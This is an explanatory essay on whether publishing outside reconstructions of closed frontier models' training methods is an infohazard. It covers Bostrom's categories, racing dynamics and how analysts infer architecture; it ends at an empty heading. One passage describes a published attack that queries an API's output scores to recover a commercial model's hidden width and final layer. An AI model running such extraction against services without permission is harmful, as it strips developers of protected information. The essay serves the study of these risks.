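# Infohazard concerns about publishing reconstructions of how closed frontier AI models are trained

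## What a technical reconstruction is and what makes information hazardous

A technical reconstruction is an outsider's account, inferred from public evidence, of how a developer probably built or trained an AI model whose methods it keeps secret. Academics, journalists and independent analysts write these accounts because the developers of the strongest models no longer explain their training in detail. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI think a good reconstruction can do harm because other developers may learn from it and build powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to make them safe. True information that does harm by spreading is called an "information hazard", or infohazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the concept in 2011, and writers on AI have since adopted it.

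### The parts of a training method

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and training methods to itself and sells access through an app or programming interface.

Anyone who wanted to repeat a model's training would need to know about its architecture, data, pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute. The architecture is the layout of the network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and how many parameters they hold. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Data covers the text, code and images that the model learns from, and how the developer filters and mixes them. In pretraining, the first stage, the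 model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, people rated the answers, and training adjusted the model towards answers that such raters would probably like. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, and it determines how many chips a developer needs and for how long.

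Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists training data, computation and improved algorithms as the ingredients of AI progress. A developer can buy the computation and much of the data. The algorithms are knowledge, and so are the many small decisions about how to select data and order the steps of training. A technical reconstruction is an attempt to recover that knowledge.

### What developers stopped disclosing

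Secrecy about methods is newer than secrecy about weights. OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3, its 2020 model, only through its own servers, but the model's size was public knowledge. It had about 175 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as its predecessor, according to the survey *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023). This openness about methods ended with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a transformer, pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI declined to give any other details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. In interviews for *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), the researchers discussed methods only in general terms. They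 would not disclose even the carbon footprint, which an outsider might have used to estimate the electricity consumed and, from that, the compute.

OpenAI did publish one piece of quantitative method. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on a model, $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. In the accompanying graph, OpenAI set GPT-4's own compute to 1, so readers could see the shape of the curve without learning the absolute amount. An outside paper from the same month, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), uses the graph and scaling laws from earlier research to estimate the model's size. From that size it infers that the training data was some 28 trillion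 tokens, about sixty times what was available for GPT-3. OpenAI's report gave no figure to check this against. The estimate is a small reconstruction, typical in that each step depends on an assumption only the developer could confirm.

Frontier labs are the developers that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026, they still normally publish test scores and safety assessments with a new model but say little about how they made it.

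### The reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become an important reason in future, as models grew capable enough to do serious harm. In an interview with The Verge that week, he emphasized safety much more. He said OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake ("Flat out, we were wrong", quoted in Fortune, 2023) because he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can, to be so potent.

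A company that profits from secrecy can easily add a safety reason, so remarks of this kind are weak evidence of motive. The evidence for Anthropic is somewhat better. In the week before GPT-4 appeared, Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Capabilities research here means work that makes AI better at tasks in general, such as more efficient language models or improved reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic continued to publish safety research. It also said that it had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. Holding back a product costs money, which gives the stated reason some weight. But the account is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic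 now sells Claude, so it has the same commercial interest in secrecy as its rivals.

Both motives have surfaced at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, suggested to TIME that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, counts his remark among the signs of growing concern about risk. Later reports point to business motives. In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter vetting of the lab's papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several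 approvals. Some of the work reportedly held back had little to do with training recipes. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* lists results that showed Google's own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. If the unnamed scientists are right, the lab holds back a good deal of research for commercial reasons, even when publishing it would not be hazardous.

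Commercial pressure has since increased. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the lab in April 2026 to move faster, and that Hassabis handed over to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that August and became chair. A lab in that position has little reason to resume open publication.

### How a reconstruction differs from a leak, a theft or a copy

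Information about a closed model can reach outsiders in several ways, and the objections to them differ. In a leak, an insider passes on something confidential. In a theft, an intruder or an employee takes the weights or internal documents. In distillation, someone trains a model on another model's outputs and acquires some of the original's abilities without having to learn how its developer produced them. A developer can also publish its own method, in which case it vouches for the account and chooses what to leave out.

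The writer of a reconstruction works from evidence that every rival can see, without breaking a confidence or taking property, but cannot vouch for the result. The writer's best defence is that a well-staffed laboratory could presumably do the same work from that evidence, although people dispute how far independent labs arrive at the same ideas. In practice, reconstructions and leaks are not always separate, because rumours from former employees get into outside analyses. An analyst who backs up a rumour with independent evidence makes the leak more useful.

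Publication by any of these routes is hard to undo, but a writer who withholds a finding can still release it later. Wasil and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a reason for caution when the consequences are very uncertain.

### Bostrom's typology applied to training methods

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such harms but expressly did not assess how serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling a reconstruction an infohazard therefore means that it carries a risk, but leaves open whether to publish it.

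The restriction to true information is awkward to apply to reconstructions, which are guesses. A wrong guess may waste a competitor's time. But a reconstruction can describe a method that works even if the lab in question never used it. A follower, meaning a developer behind the frontier that could catch up by learning what the leaders do, cares about what works. What the leader did matters to it mainly as evidence that a method is worth the expense of trying.

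Bostrom distinguished several forms in which hazardous information can spread, and four apply here. The first is a data hazard, which comes from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, to use his examples. The equivalents in AI would be training code, exact settings or the precise composition of a dataset. Public evidence rarely reveals these, so a reconstruction is less likely than a leak or a theft to create a data hazard.

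An idea hazard does not require such detail. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. Most of what a reconstruction offers is general in this way, such as which kind of reward the lab probably used, at which stage, and on which kinds of task. Part of the hazard exists before anyone writes a reconstruction, because selling the model already shows that the result is achievable. OpenAI, as a developer, faced the same problem and observed in its GPT-4 report that a quiet launch does little to slow competitors when the public can try a striking new capability for itself.

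Attention hazards concern ideas that are already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of options to consider, and a writer who points out the most promising ones shortens the search. The same holds for a developer trying to improve a model. Researchers publish far more training techniques than any company can test at full scale, so a credible claim that a leading lab relies on one of them helps a follower decide where to use its compute. Prior publication is therefore an incomplete defence of a reconstruction, especially if the analyst's contribution was to pick the right three papers out of thousands. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information backfire, because people infer that whatever someone tries to hide must be valuable.

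Template hazards arise from examples that others can imitate. Bostrom was thinking partly of processes and organisational structures that give a firm an advantage and that a competitor might copy. A reconstruction that describes a whole training pipeline, including the order of the stages and how much effort each deserves, could serve as a template even if every component were familiar.

Bostrom also classified hazards by their effect. One category, the intellectual property hazard, covers the labs' commercial worry: the risk that another firm obtains a company's intellectual property and so weakens its competitive position. He names reverse-engineering as one way this can happen. Any accurate reconstruction creates this hazard for the lab it describes, but the loss falls on the company, so a lab's complaint about it does not show that the public is in danger.

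The breadth of the catalogue has caused some confusion, because it includes information that hurts the person who learns it, such as a spoiler, or a secret that makes its holder a target. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, uses the word just as broadly, and its entry on the subject includes both a formula for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm. The AI safety company Conjecture needed a definition that its staff could follow, and complained in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that this breadth left the word underspecified. Some writers on AI now prefer "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the people who hold it but harms the world when it spreads beyond them. The term suits training methods well, because an engineer who works out how a rival trained its model is not harmed by knowing it,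 and the danger begins when he tells others. "Infohazard" is still the more common word, and in arguments about AI training it nearly always has this narrower sense.

### A faster frontier and a smaller gap

People who worry about publishing training methods fear two different outcomes, which they often conflate. OpenAI's GPT-4 report does this with the term "acceleration risk," which covers racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the earlier arrival of powerful AI.

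Counterfactual speed-up is how much earlier a development arrives because of a publication. Suppose the leading lab would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and a follower in 36. If a reconstruction contains nothing new to the leader but saves the follower six months, the capability still arrives in month 24, but the leader's head start falls from twelve months to six. If a second leading lab instead finds a missing piece in the reconstruction and reaches the capability in month 21, while the follower also gains three months and arrives in month 33, the gap is still twelve months, but the world has three months less to prepare.

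Wasil and colleagues argue that a smaller gap between leading developers and their competitors is also dangerous, because a leader with competitors close behind feels pressure to cut corners, while one with a comfortable head start can spend time on safety. They imagine twenty labs all within three months of the frontier. They add that if nine in ten developers are careful, the remaining tenth may be the most likely to release something dangerous, so information open to everyone disproportionately helps careless developers. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the leaders being fairly responsible. If the leaders are not, concentrating the technology in a few firms could itself be undesirable.

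A leading lab learns nothing from an account of what it already does, so the most direct effect of publishing one is to narrow the gap between that lab and its competitors. Publication can also advance the frontier indirectly, if another leading lab learns a technique it was missing or if the front-runner speeds up because its competitors are closer. Wasil and colleagues expect restrictions on publishing to have only a small effect on when the most advanced AI arrives, compared with their effect on racing, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

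Bostrom observed that a country can speed up its military research without lengthening its lead. If it cannot keep its secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies, inventing new generations faster only brings both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The leader may do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. By the same reasoning, a frontier lab gains little lasting advantage by hurrying if outsiders can work out its methods soon after each release. A follower that catches up quickly after a disclosure shows that the gap can close, but not whether the frontier moved any faster.

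## How outsiders infer the methods behind a closed model

Outsiders infer a training method from evidence such as a sentence in a safety document, the price of an answer, or a research paper that seems to fit. The developer's own statements are usually the best evidence. The weakest evidence is a resemblance between what a model does well and someone else's published technique, though some reconstructions have relied entirely on it.

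### Official documents

Labs rarely choose to disclose a model's architecture. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only. The model's system card, which is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks, describes the training data and process in a few paragraphs. The data came from the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates, filtered the rest, and after pretraining trained the model further towards the values it wants Claude to have. Those paragraphs don't give the model's layout or parameter count. Anthropic's website has an entry headed "Model architecture and training methodology" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, but it mentions only pretraining on large, diverse datasets and "substantial post-training".

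Documents published for other purposes can reveal more. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards see the model's chain of thought, the working a model writes before it answers. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic disclosed this because it affects how far anyone can trust the model's written reasoning, but it also shows competitors some of the task types that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, found a similar hint in Anthropic's report on a series of bugs. Some of the bugs had affected only models running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which showed outsiders a little about how Anthropic divides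 its work among different kinds of hardware.

A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing error, so an analyst can trust admissions like these. But they reveal only what the company chooses to disclose. Anthropic removed several passages from the risk update "for intellectual property protection". Its system card attributes the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview to factors other than AI speeding up the company's research, but doesn't identify those factors.

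### Price, speed and compute

Anyone can look up what a model costs and time its answers. Both depend partly on its size, because to produce each token the chips must read from memory every parameter that the token uses. This puts a ceiling on the speed at which a model can answer a single user:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{N \times b}$$

Here $B$ is the rate at which the chips can read memory, in bytes per second; $N$ is the number of parameters each token uses; and $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter.

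Patel and Wong (2023) applied this reasoning to GPT-4 in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. They estimated that a model must generate about 33 tokens per second to keep up with even a very fast reader. By their calculation, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cannot reach that speed with a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token; the limit is closer to 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed, on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. If GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, as they reported, it must have been "sparse", meaning that it used only some of them for each token.

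The argument depends on that "if", because a conventional model small enough to stay under the limit could also have answered at reading speed. Patel and Wong could not have inferred GPT-4's size from price and speed alone. These clues indicate roughly how much computation goes into each token.

Price is the less reliable of the two because it includes a profit margin that outsiders cannot see. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges around half as much for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as for Mythos Preview, and twice as much as for Claude Opus 4.8. The cut from Mythos Preview's price could reflect a smaller model, but cheaper hardware or a wish for more customers would explain it equally well. The article also reports a wait of 108 seconds before the first token of an answer. These models always reason before they reply, so the delay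 probably depends more on how long they reason than on how they are built.

Estimates of training compute have a similar weakness. Analysts work from the number of chips, how long they ran and how efficiently, or back from a reported cost. A common rule of thumb then relates compute to the model and its data:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ is again the number of parameters that each token uses, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Even an exact value for $C$ does not determine $N$ or $D$. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs the same compute as one that uses 300 billion and trains on 10 trillion. A compute estimate can rule out a design that would have needed more compute than the lab had, but it doesn't show what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

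### Measuring a hidden dimension from the outputs

Tests of a model's behaviour usually give only indirect evidence about its design. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the exact width of several commercial models from their answers alone.

Once a prompt has passed through all of a model's layers, the network holds a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list, $h$, is the hidden dimension, or width. A final table of weights, $W$, converts the hidden state into a much longer list of scores, one for each token that the model could write next:

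$$z = W\,g(p)$$

In this equation, $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the hidden state and $z$ is the list of scores. Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. A LLaMA model therefore outputs 32,000 scores, but it computes them all from a few thousand numbers, so they cannot vary independently. The scores lie in a space with no more dimensions than the hidden state, just as a dot on a sheet of paper hanging in a room takes three coordinates to locate but can move in only two dimensions.

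Anyone who collects enough complete lists of scores will find that each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. If $Q$ is a table with one list of scores in each column, then

$$\text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where the rank is the number of independent directions in the table. With more than $h$ lists the two sides are almost always equal, so counting the directions gives the width. Rounding errors blur the count, but on five of six open models Carlini and colleagues got within one of the right answer. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 and gave 757. They traced the gap to the model itself, which in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

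With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then tested their method on five of its commercial models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, all of which OpenAI confirmed. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. The three published widths belonged to models that OpenAI had since retired.

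Carlini and colleagues did not extract the final layer of the newer models, and they deleted the data from their attack. Before publishing, they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the method worked on them. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, which made an approximate value public even though Carlini's team had withheld theirs.

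A model's width often correlates with its total size but does not determine it, and the method reveals nothing about training data or reinforcement learning. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past the final layer. They also showed that a provider could distort the measurement by padding that layer, and made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that if the network passes its information through a narrower stage just before the end, the measured width overstates how many dimensions carry content.

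### Staff remarks and the GPT-4 report

Lab staff know how their models are trained, but in public they tend to speak in general terms. Willison quotes an explanation from Anthropic of "compute multipliers", improvements that let a lab train an equally good model with less compute. A fourfold multiplier cuts 100 units of compute to 25, and successive multipliers compound. A competitor learns from this that Anthropic has found several such improvements, but not what they are. Staff may say more in private, and their remarks can reach analysts as rumour.

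Outside accounts of GPT-4's design mixed rumour with inference. In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released the model, Patel (2023) set out in *The AI Brick Wall* to predict which techniques it would use. In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts" made up of eight networks of 220 billion parameters each. In this design, a small routing network sends each token to only some of the larger networks, the experts, which makes the model sparse. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were passing such information around but did not want to say it aloud.

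Patel and Wong published their report in July. Most of it was behind a paywall, but the details soon leaked onto Twitter. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the report described a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. The model had sixteen experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which were used for each token. According to the report, training used about 13 trillion tokens and cost around $63 million, and the data included two large collections of web text, CommonCrawl and RefinedWeb. OpenAI had not commented on the rumours.

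The July report may not be independent confirmation of what Hotz had said, because Chintala's remark suggests that the two accounts may share a source. The Decoder nonetheless took the report as confirming most of his claims. The accounts also differ on the design, although the total sizes are nearly the same. Hotz described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, while the July report described sixteen of 111 billion each, or 1.78 trillion.

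Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", without naming them. Readers can check their argument from price and speed, which supports a sparse design if the total size is accepted. But nobody could work out from a price list that a model has 120 layers or what its training data contained, so either someone who knew told them or someone guessed. The defence that a rival could have done the same work from public evidence therefore applies to their arithmetic but not to the layer count.

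### Matching a model with published papers

An analyst without sources or measurements can still search the research literature for a technique that would explain a model's strengths. Much of the early speculation about o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, took this form. OpenMythos, a software project Kye Gomez published in April 2026, turned this kind of speculation into working code.

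Gomez guessed that Claude Mythos is a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer. An ordinary transformer passes its input once through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times. A block of ten layers run eight times does about as much sequential work as eighty layers, with far fewer parameters. Some of the reasoning that other models write out as text can then happen inside the network, where nobody can read it.

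OpenMythos's description calls it a "theoretical reconstruction" based on public research and speculation, with no connection to Anthropic. The project contains code for a looped transformer with a mixture of experts, settings for seven sizes from one billion to one trillion parameters, and a script for training the three-billion version on public web text. It includes no trained weights, so the model produces gibberish until someone pays to train it. Gomez lists eight research papers and several threads on X as evidence. He is more confident about some claims than others, writing that Mythos is "suspected" to be looped but "almost certainly" has some mechanism for deciding when to stop looping.

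Gomez infers Mythos's design from its behaviour. Research suggests that looped transformers are good at combining facts in new ways, and Mythos seems good at novel problems, so Gomez concludes that looping is the reason. But a model can improve at novel problems for other reasons, such as more reinforcement learning or larger size. Few outsiders could test whether Mythos is good at novel problems, since Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners.

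The project attracted attention quickly. On 18 April, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded only three stars (users' bookmarks) for it. On 20 April, the technology site TechBriefly covered it in *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026), and by the next day anyone could install it as a standard software package.

One programmer ran the project's one-billion-parameter version on a home computer. The mechanism that keeps repeated loops from amplifying the signal out of control worked as the research behind it predicted. When he removed it from small test networks, they stopped learning within twenty steps. According to the project's description, extra loops produce deeper reasoning, but the program crashed when he tried to run more loops than its settings allowed. His tests showed that the code largely does what the published research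 describes, but they could not show whether Anthropic uses the same design.

Anthropic has published no technical paper on the architecture of Mythos. In its risk update, published before OpenMythos, Anthropic argues that if the model's written reasoning omits a topic, the model is probably not reasoning about it in a sophisticated way "beyond what is possible in a single forward pass" (one run through the network for one token). This doesn't settle whether Mythos is a looped transformer, because a looped transformer runs its loops within a single forward pass. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview can handle much longer mathematical tasks when it writes out its reasoning than when it cannot. This is slight evidence against the idea that most of the model's reasoning happens in silent loops, although a looped model might also benefit from writing out its reasoning.

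### Why many designs fit the same evidence

Probability theory gives a way to judge how much a clue should count. Suppose an analyst is comparing two possible designs, $A$ and $B$, in the light of some evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is how much likelier $A$ seemed than the other design beforehand, and the fraction before it compares how likely the evidence is under each design. If the evidence is equally likely under both, that fraction is 1, and the evidence shouldn't change anyone's view of which design is likelier, however striking it looks.

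In 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discussed rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped model may need fewer reasoning tokens before it answers, but he noted that a bigger model would too, so a shorter chain of thought is weak evidence for looping over greater size.

A model's size is hard to infer from its performance. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier attempts to estimate it by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose size was public. Any improvement in method makes that comparison less reliable. For example, one study that Gomez cites found that a looped model with 770 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 1.3 billion trained on the same data.

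Reconstructions of a whole system also require many guesses to be right at once. If an account makes six independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 26%. Most of the claims in OpenMythos instead share the assumption that Mythos is looped, so they would be wrong together if it is not. A reconstruction would be better founded if it combined different kinds of evidence, such as an official admission and a measurement, because these are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

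### How specific a reconstruction can be

Reconstructions also vary in how much they spell out, and this affects how much work they could save another developer.

| Level of detail | Example | What a developer would still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| General direction | "The lab uses more reinforcement learning" | Which tasks to use, what to reward and how much to spend |
| Named technique | "The model is a looped transformer" | How to make the technique work in a large model |
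| Outline of the whole method | The stages of training in order, with the purpose of each | The quantities and most of the engineering |
| Quantities | Sixteen experts and 13 trillion tokens, as Patel and Wong reported for GPT-4 | The code and the data |
| Working code with settings | OpenMythos | Whether the design performs well at full scale, which takes compute to find out |

A specific account is not necessarily accurate. OpenMythos is in the bottom row and rests on some of the weakest evidence. Carlini and colleagues learned only about the final layers of the commercial models, but all five widths they measured were correct. TechBriefly reports that Gomez considers his code worth having whether or not Mythos is really a looped transformer. A developer who wanted to try looping could indeed start from it instead of writing a first version.

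## How a published description could speed up other developers

A published description speeds up another developer only if it is correct, at least in the sense that the method works, and tells that developer something new. The developer must also believe it and have the compute and skill to use it.

It is hard to tell from the literature whether an idea is new. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, points out that researchers can't publish a paper saying that they tried an idea and it failed. Several doctoral students may have tried and dropped a simple idea that appears nowhere in the literature, so an outsider who thinks of it has often found something neither new nor correct. A reconstruction is less prone to this problem because it starts from a model that works. If an analyst shows convincingly that a leading lab succeeded with a technique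 others had abandoned, even the people who abandoned it learn that it can work.

Most readers of a published description lack the compute and skill to train a model from it. Ben Cottier studied how models resembling GPT-3 spread among developers after OpenAI described the original in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of his study, gives 85% confidence that for two years the only known developers of such models were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, some of them working with universities or state bodies. Compute was the main obstacle, followed by experienced staff. Information helped most the developers that already had both, such as DeepMind and Google's own AI labs. They seemed to lack the insight that such models are very useful and that making them larger improves them predictably.

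A description that meets these conditions can save other developers time by proving that something is possible, shortening a search, drawing attention to a problem, or supplying code.

### Proof that something is possible

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper but did not release the model's weights or training software. Seven months later DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Meta, which explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, published OPT-175B after 23 months. By then replication had become much cheaper, partly because chips had improved and partly because more insights and software were public. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute, including failed attempts, compared with OpenAI's $49 million. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed.

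Cottier guesses in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that knowing GPT-3 existed sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months. His 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months, and he couldn't separate the effect of the paper from the effects of insider knowledge or the later excitement. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had already begun scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

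The GPT-3 paper's technical content was probably not the most important thing about it. Cottier quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane, who reports that OpenAI based its release strategy on the assumption that the model was the hard thing for bad actors to recreate and that the papers contained no truly novel insights. Some researchers who worried about risk thought the GPT-3 paper was the dangerous part, because it showed how much a developer could gain just by training a bigger network with more compute and data.

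A reconstruction usually comes too late to prove that a capability is achievable, because the model is already on sale. It can still show that a particular method is enough to achieve it, which might matter a great deal to a developer who is trying to catch up and hesitating over an unusual architecture.

### A shorter search

Suppose a developer could pursue twenty directions. Exactly one of them works, all look equally promising, and each takes a month to test. If the developer tests them one at a time in random order and stops at the one that works, the expected time is

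$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 20}{20} = \frac{20 + 1}{2} = 10.5 \text{ months}$$

A correct hint that rules out ten of the directions reduces the expected search time to $(10+1)/2 = 5.5$ months. This saves five months, nearly half the original expected time, even though the developer still doesn't know which of the remaining directions is right.

Reconstructions are often wrong, however. If the answer lies among the ten directions that the hint excluded, a developer who trusts the hint wastes ten months on the others and then needs another 5.5 on average. When the hint has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected time is

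$$5.5p + 15.5(1 - p) = 15.5 - 10p$$

If the hint is right with probability $p = 0.8$, the search takes 7.5 months on average, so the hint saves three months instead of the five that a fully reliable hint would save. With $p = 0.5$ the search takes 10.5 months, the same as with no hint, because ten directions picked at random would include the right one half the time. A hint with $p$ below 0.5 slows down a developer who believes it.

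The months saved also depend on the lab testing one direction at a time. A lab with enough chips to test all twenty at once gets its answer in a month with or without the hint, though the hint still saves compute by cutting the test runs from twenty to ten.

### Attention and ready-made code

Attention changes how many people work on a problem and how much their employers let them spend on it. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor in his cases, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. Excitement surged some time after the paper, when people began posting demonstrations of the model on Twitter. Cottier is very unsure whether that excitement changed the decisions of particular leading labs. A popular reconstruction could similarly concentrate effort on a technique, which would delay the people who pursue it if the technique is a dead end.

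Ready-made code reduces the skill a developer needs. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, its software for training large language models across many chips, in September 2019. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, told Shevlane that with this code and enough money a high school student could do it. Well-funded developers benefited as well as amateurs: Meta used parts of Megatron-LM for OPT-175B, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs used it for its own large model. The code didn't remove most of the compute cost, and Sid Black, who worked on EleutherAI's model, found it frustrating and time-consuming to extend, but "really fast".

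Nvidia's later work on Megatron-LM also filled a gap that OpenAI had left by keeping its training software private. Cottier calls this kind of process a diffusion cascade, in which other developers publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method that together make a closed model easier to reproduce. A reconstruction can contribute to a cascade by showing which public pieces fit together. Few reconstructions come with code as well tested as Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had used to train a model with eight billion parameters.

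### Who says it, and to whom

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to Millidge that the hazard depends less on the words than on who says them, to whom and in what context. He expects that AI will need at least one more fundamental change of approach before it transforms the world. He thinks somebody has probably already proposed the right one without persuading anyone. If a random person announces it, that is probably not an infohazard even if the person is right, because random people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. The same words could matter a great deal in a keynote speech by a leader of the field. They could also matter coming from someone who controls research funding, explains things unusually well, or publishes working code along with the claim.

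The risk of publishing a claim like "this lab trains its model with technique X" depends on whether it appears in an anonymous post or in a report by an analyst with a record of being right. It depends just as much on who reads it. A well-funded developer that is behind might reorder its research programme in response, but a reader without chips can do little with the information.

A speaker's obscurity only partly limits the spread of a claim, because someone more prominent can repeat it, as the press did with OpenMythos. Byrnes also warns against treating an idea as harmless because it has not yet produced impressive results. In his analogy, the first parts of a rocket do nothing to improve an aeroplane, so researchers who judged them by that standard would miss their importance. This warning applies more to original research than to reconstructions, which describe methods that have presumably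 already worked.

### A formula for the expected speed-up

For a single reader, these considerations combine into a product:

$$E = P(C) \times P(N \mid C) \times P(U \mid C, N) \times m \times s$$

$E$ is the expected speed-up in months. $C$ means that the description is correct, $N$ that it is new to the reader, and $U$ that the reader uses it, which requires believing it and having the means to act on it. $m$ is the number of months the reader then saves in that line of work, and $s$ is that work's share of overall progress.

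$P(N \mid C)$ is the chance that a description is new given that it is correct, and $P(U \mid C, N)$ is the chance that the reader uses it given that it is both. Leaving out these conditions can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that half of an analyst's claims are correct and half are new. If the new claims are mostly the failed ideas that Millidge describes, the proportion that are both could be close to zero, rather than the quarter that simple multiplication gives. Correctness also affects use. A careful reader tests claims on a small model first and drops many of the wrong ones, so a correct claim is more likely than most to reach a full-scale run.

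The number of months saved depends on when the reader would otherwise have found the method, which may be soon. The share $s$ is a simplification, because it treats progress as the sum of separate lines of work. Under that assumption, saving five months in a line that contributes a tenth of progress brings overall progress forward by about two weeks. But if all other progress depends on one missing insight, as seems to have been the case at DeepMind and Google before GPT-3, the share is close to one.

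The formula also assigns no effect to a wrong description, although a reader who trusts one can lose time, as in the search example. Because the formula covers each publication separately, it can understate the effect of a minor detail that completes a set of details already public.

### What a follower's gain does to the leader

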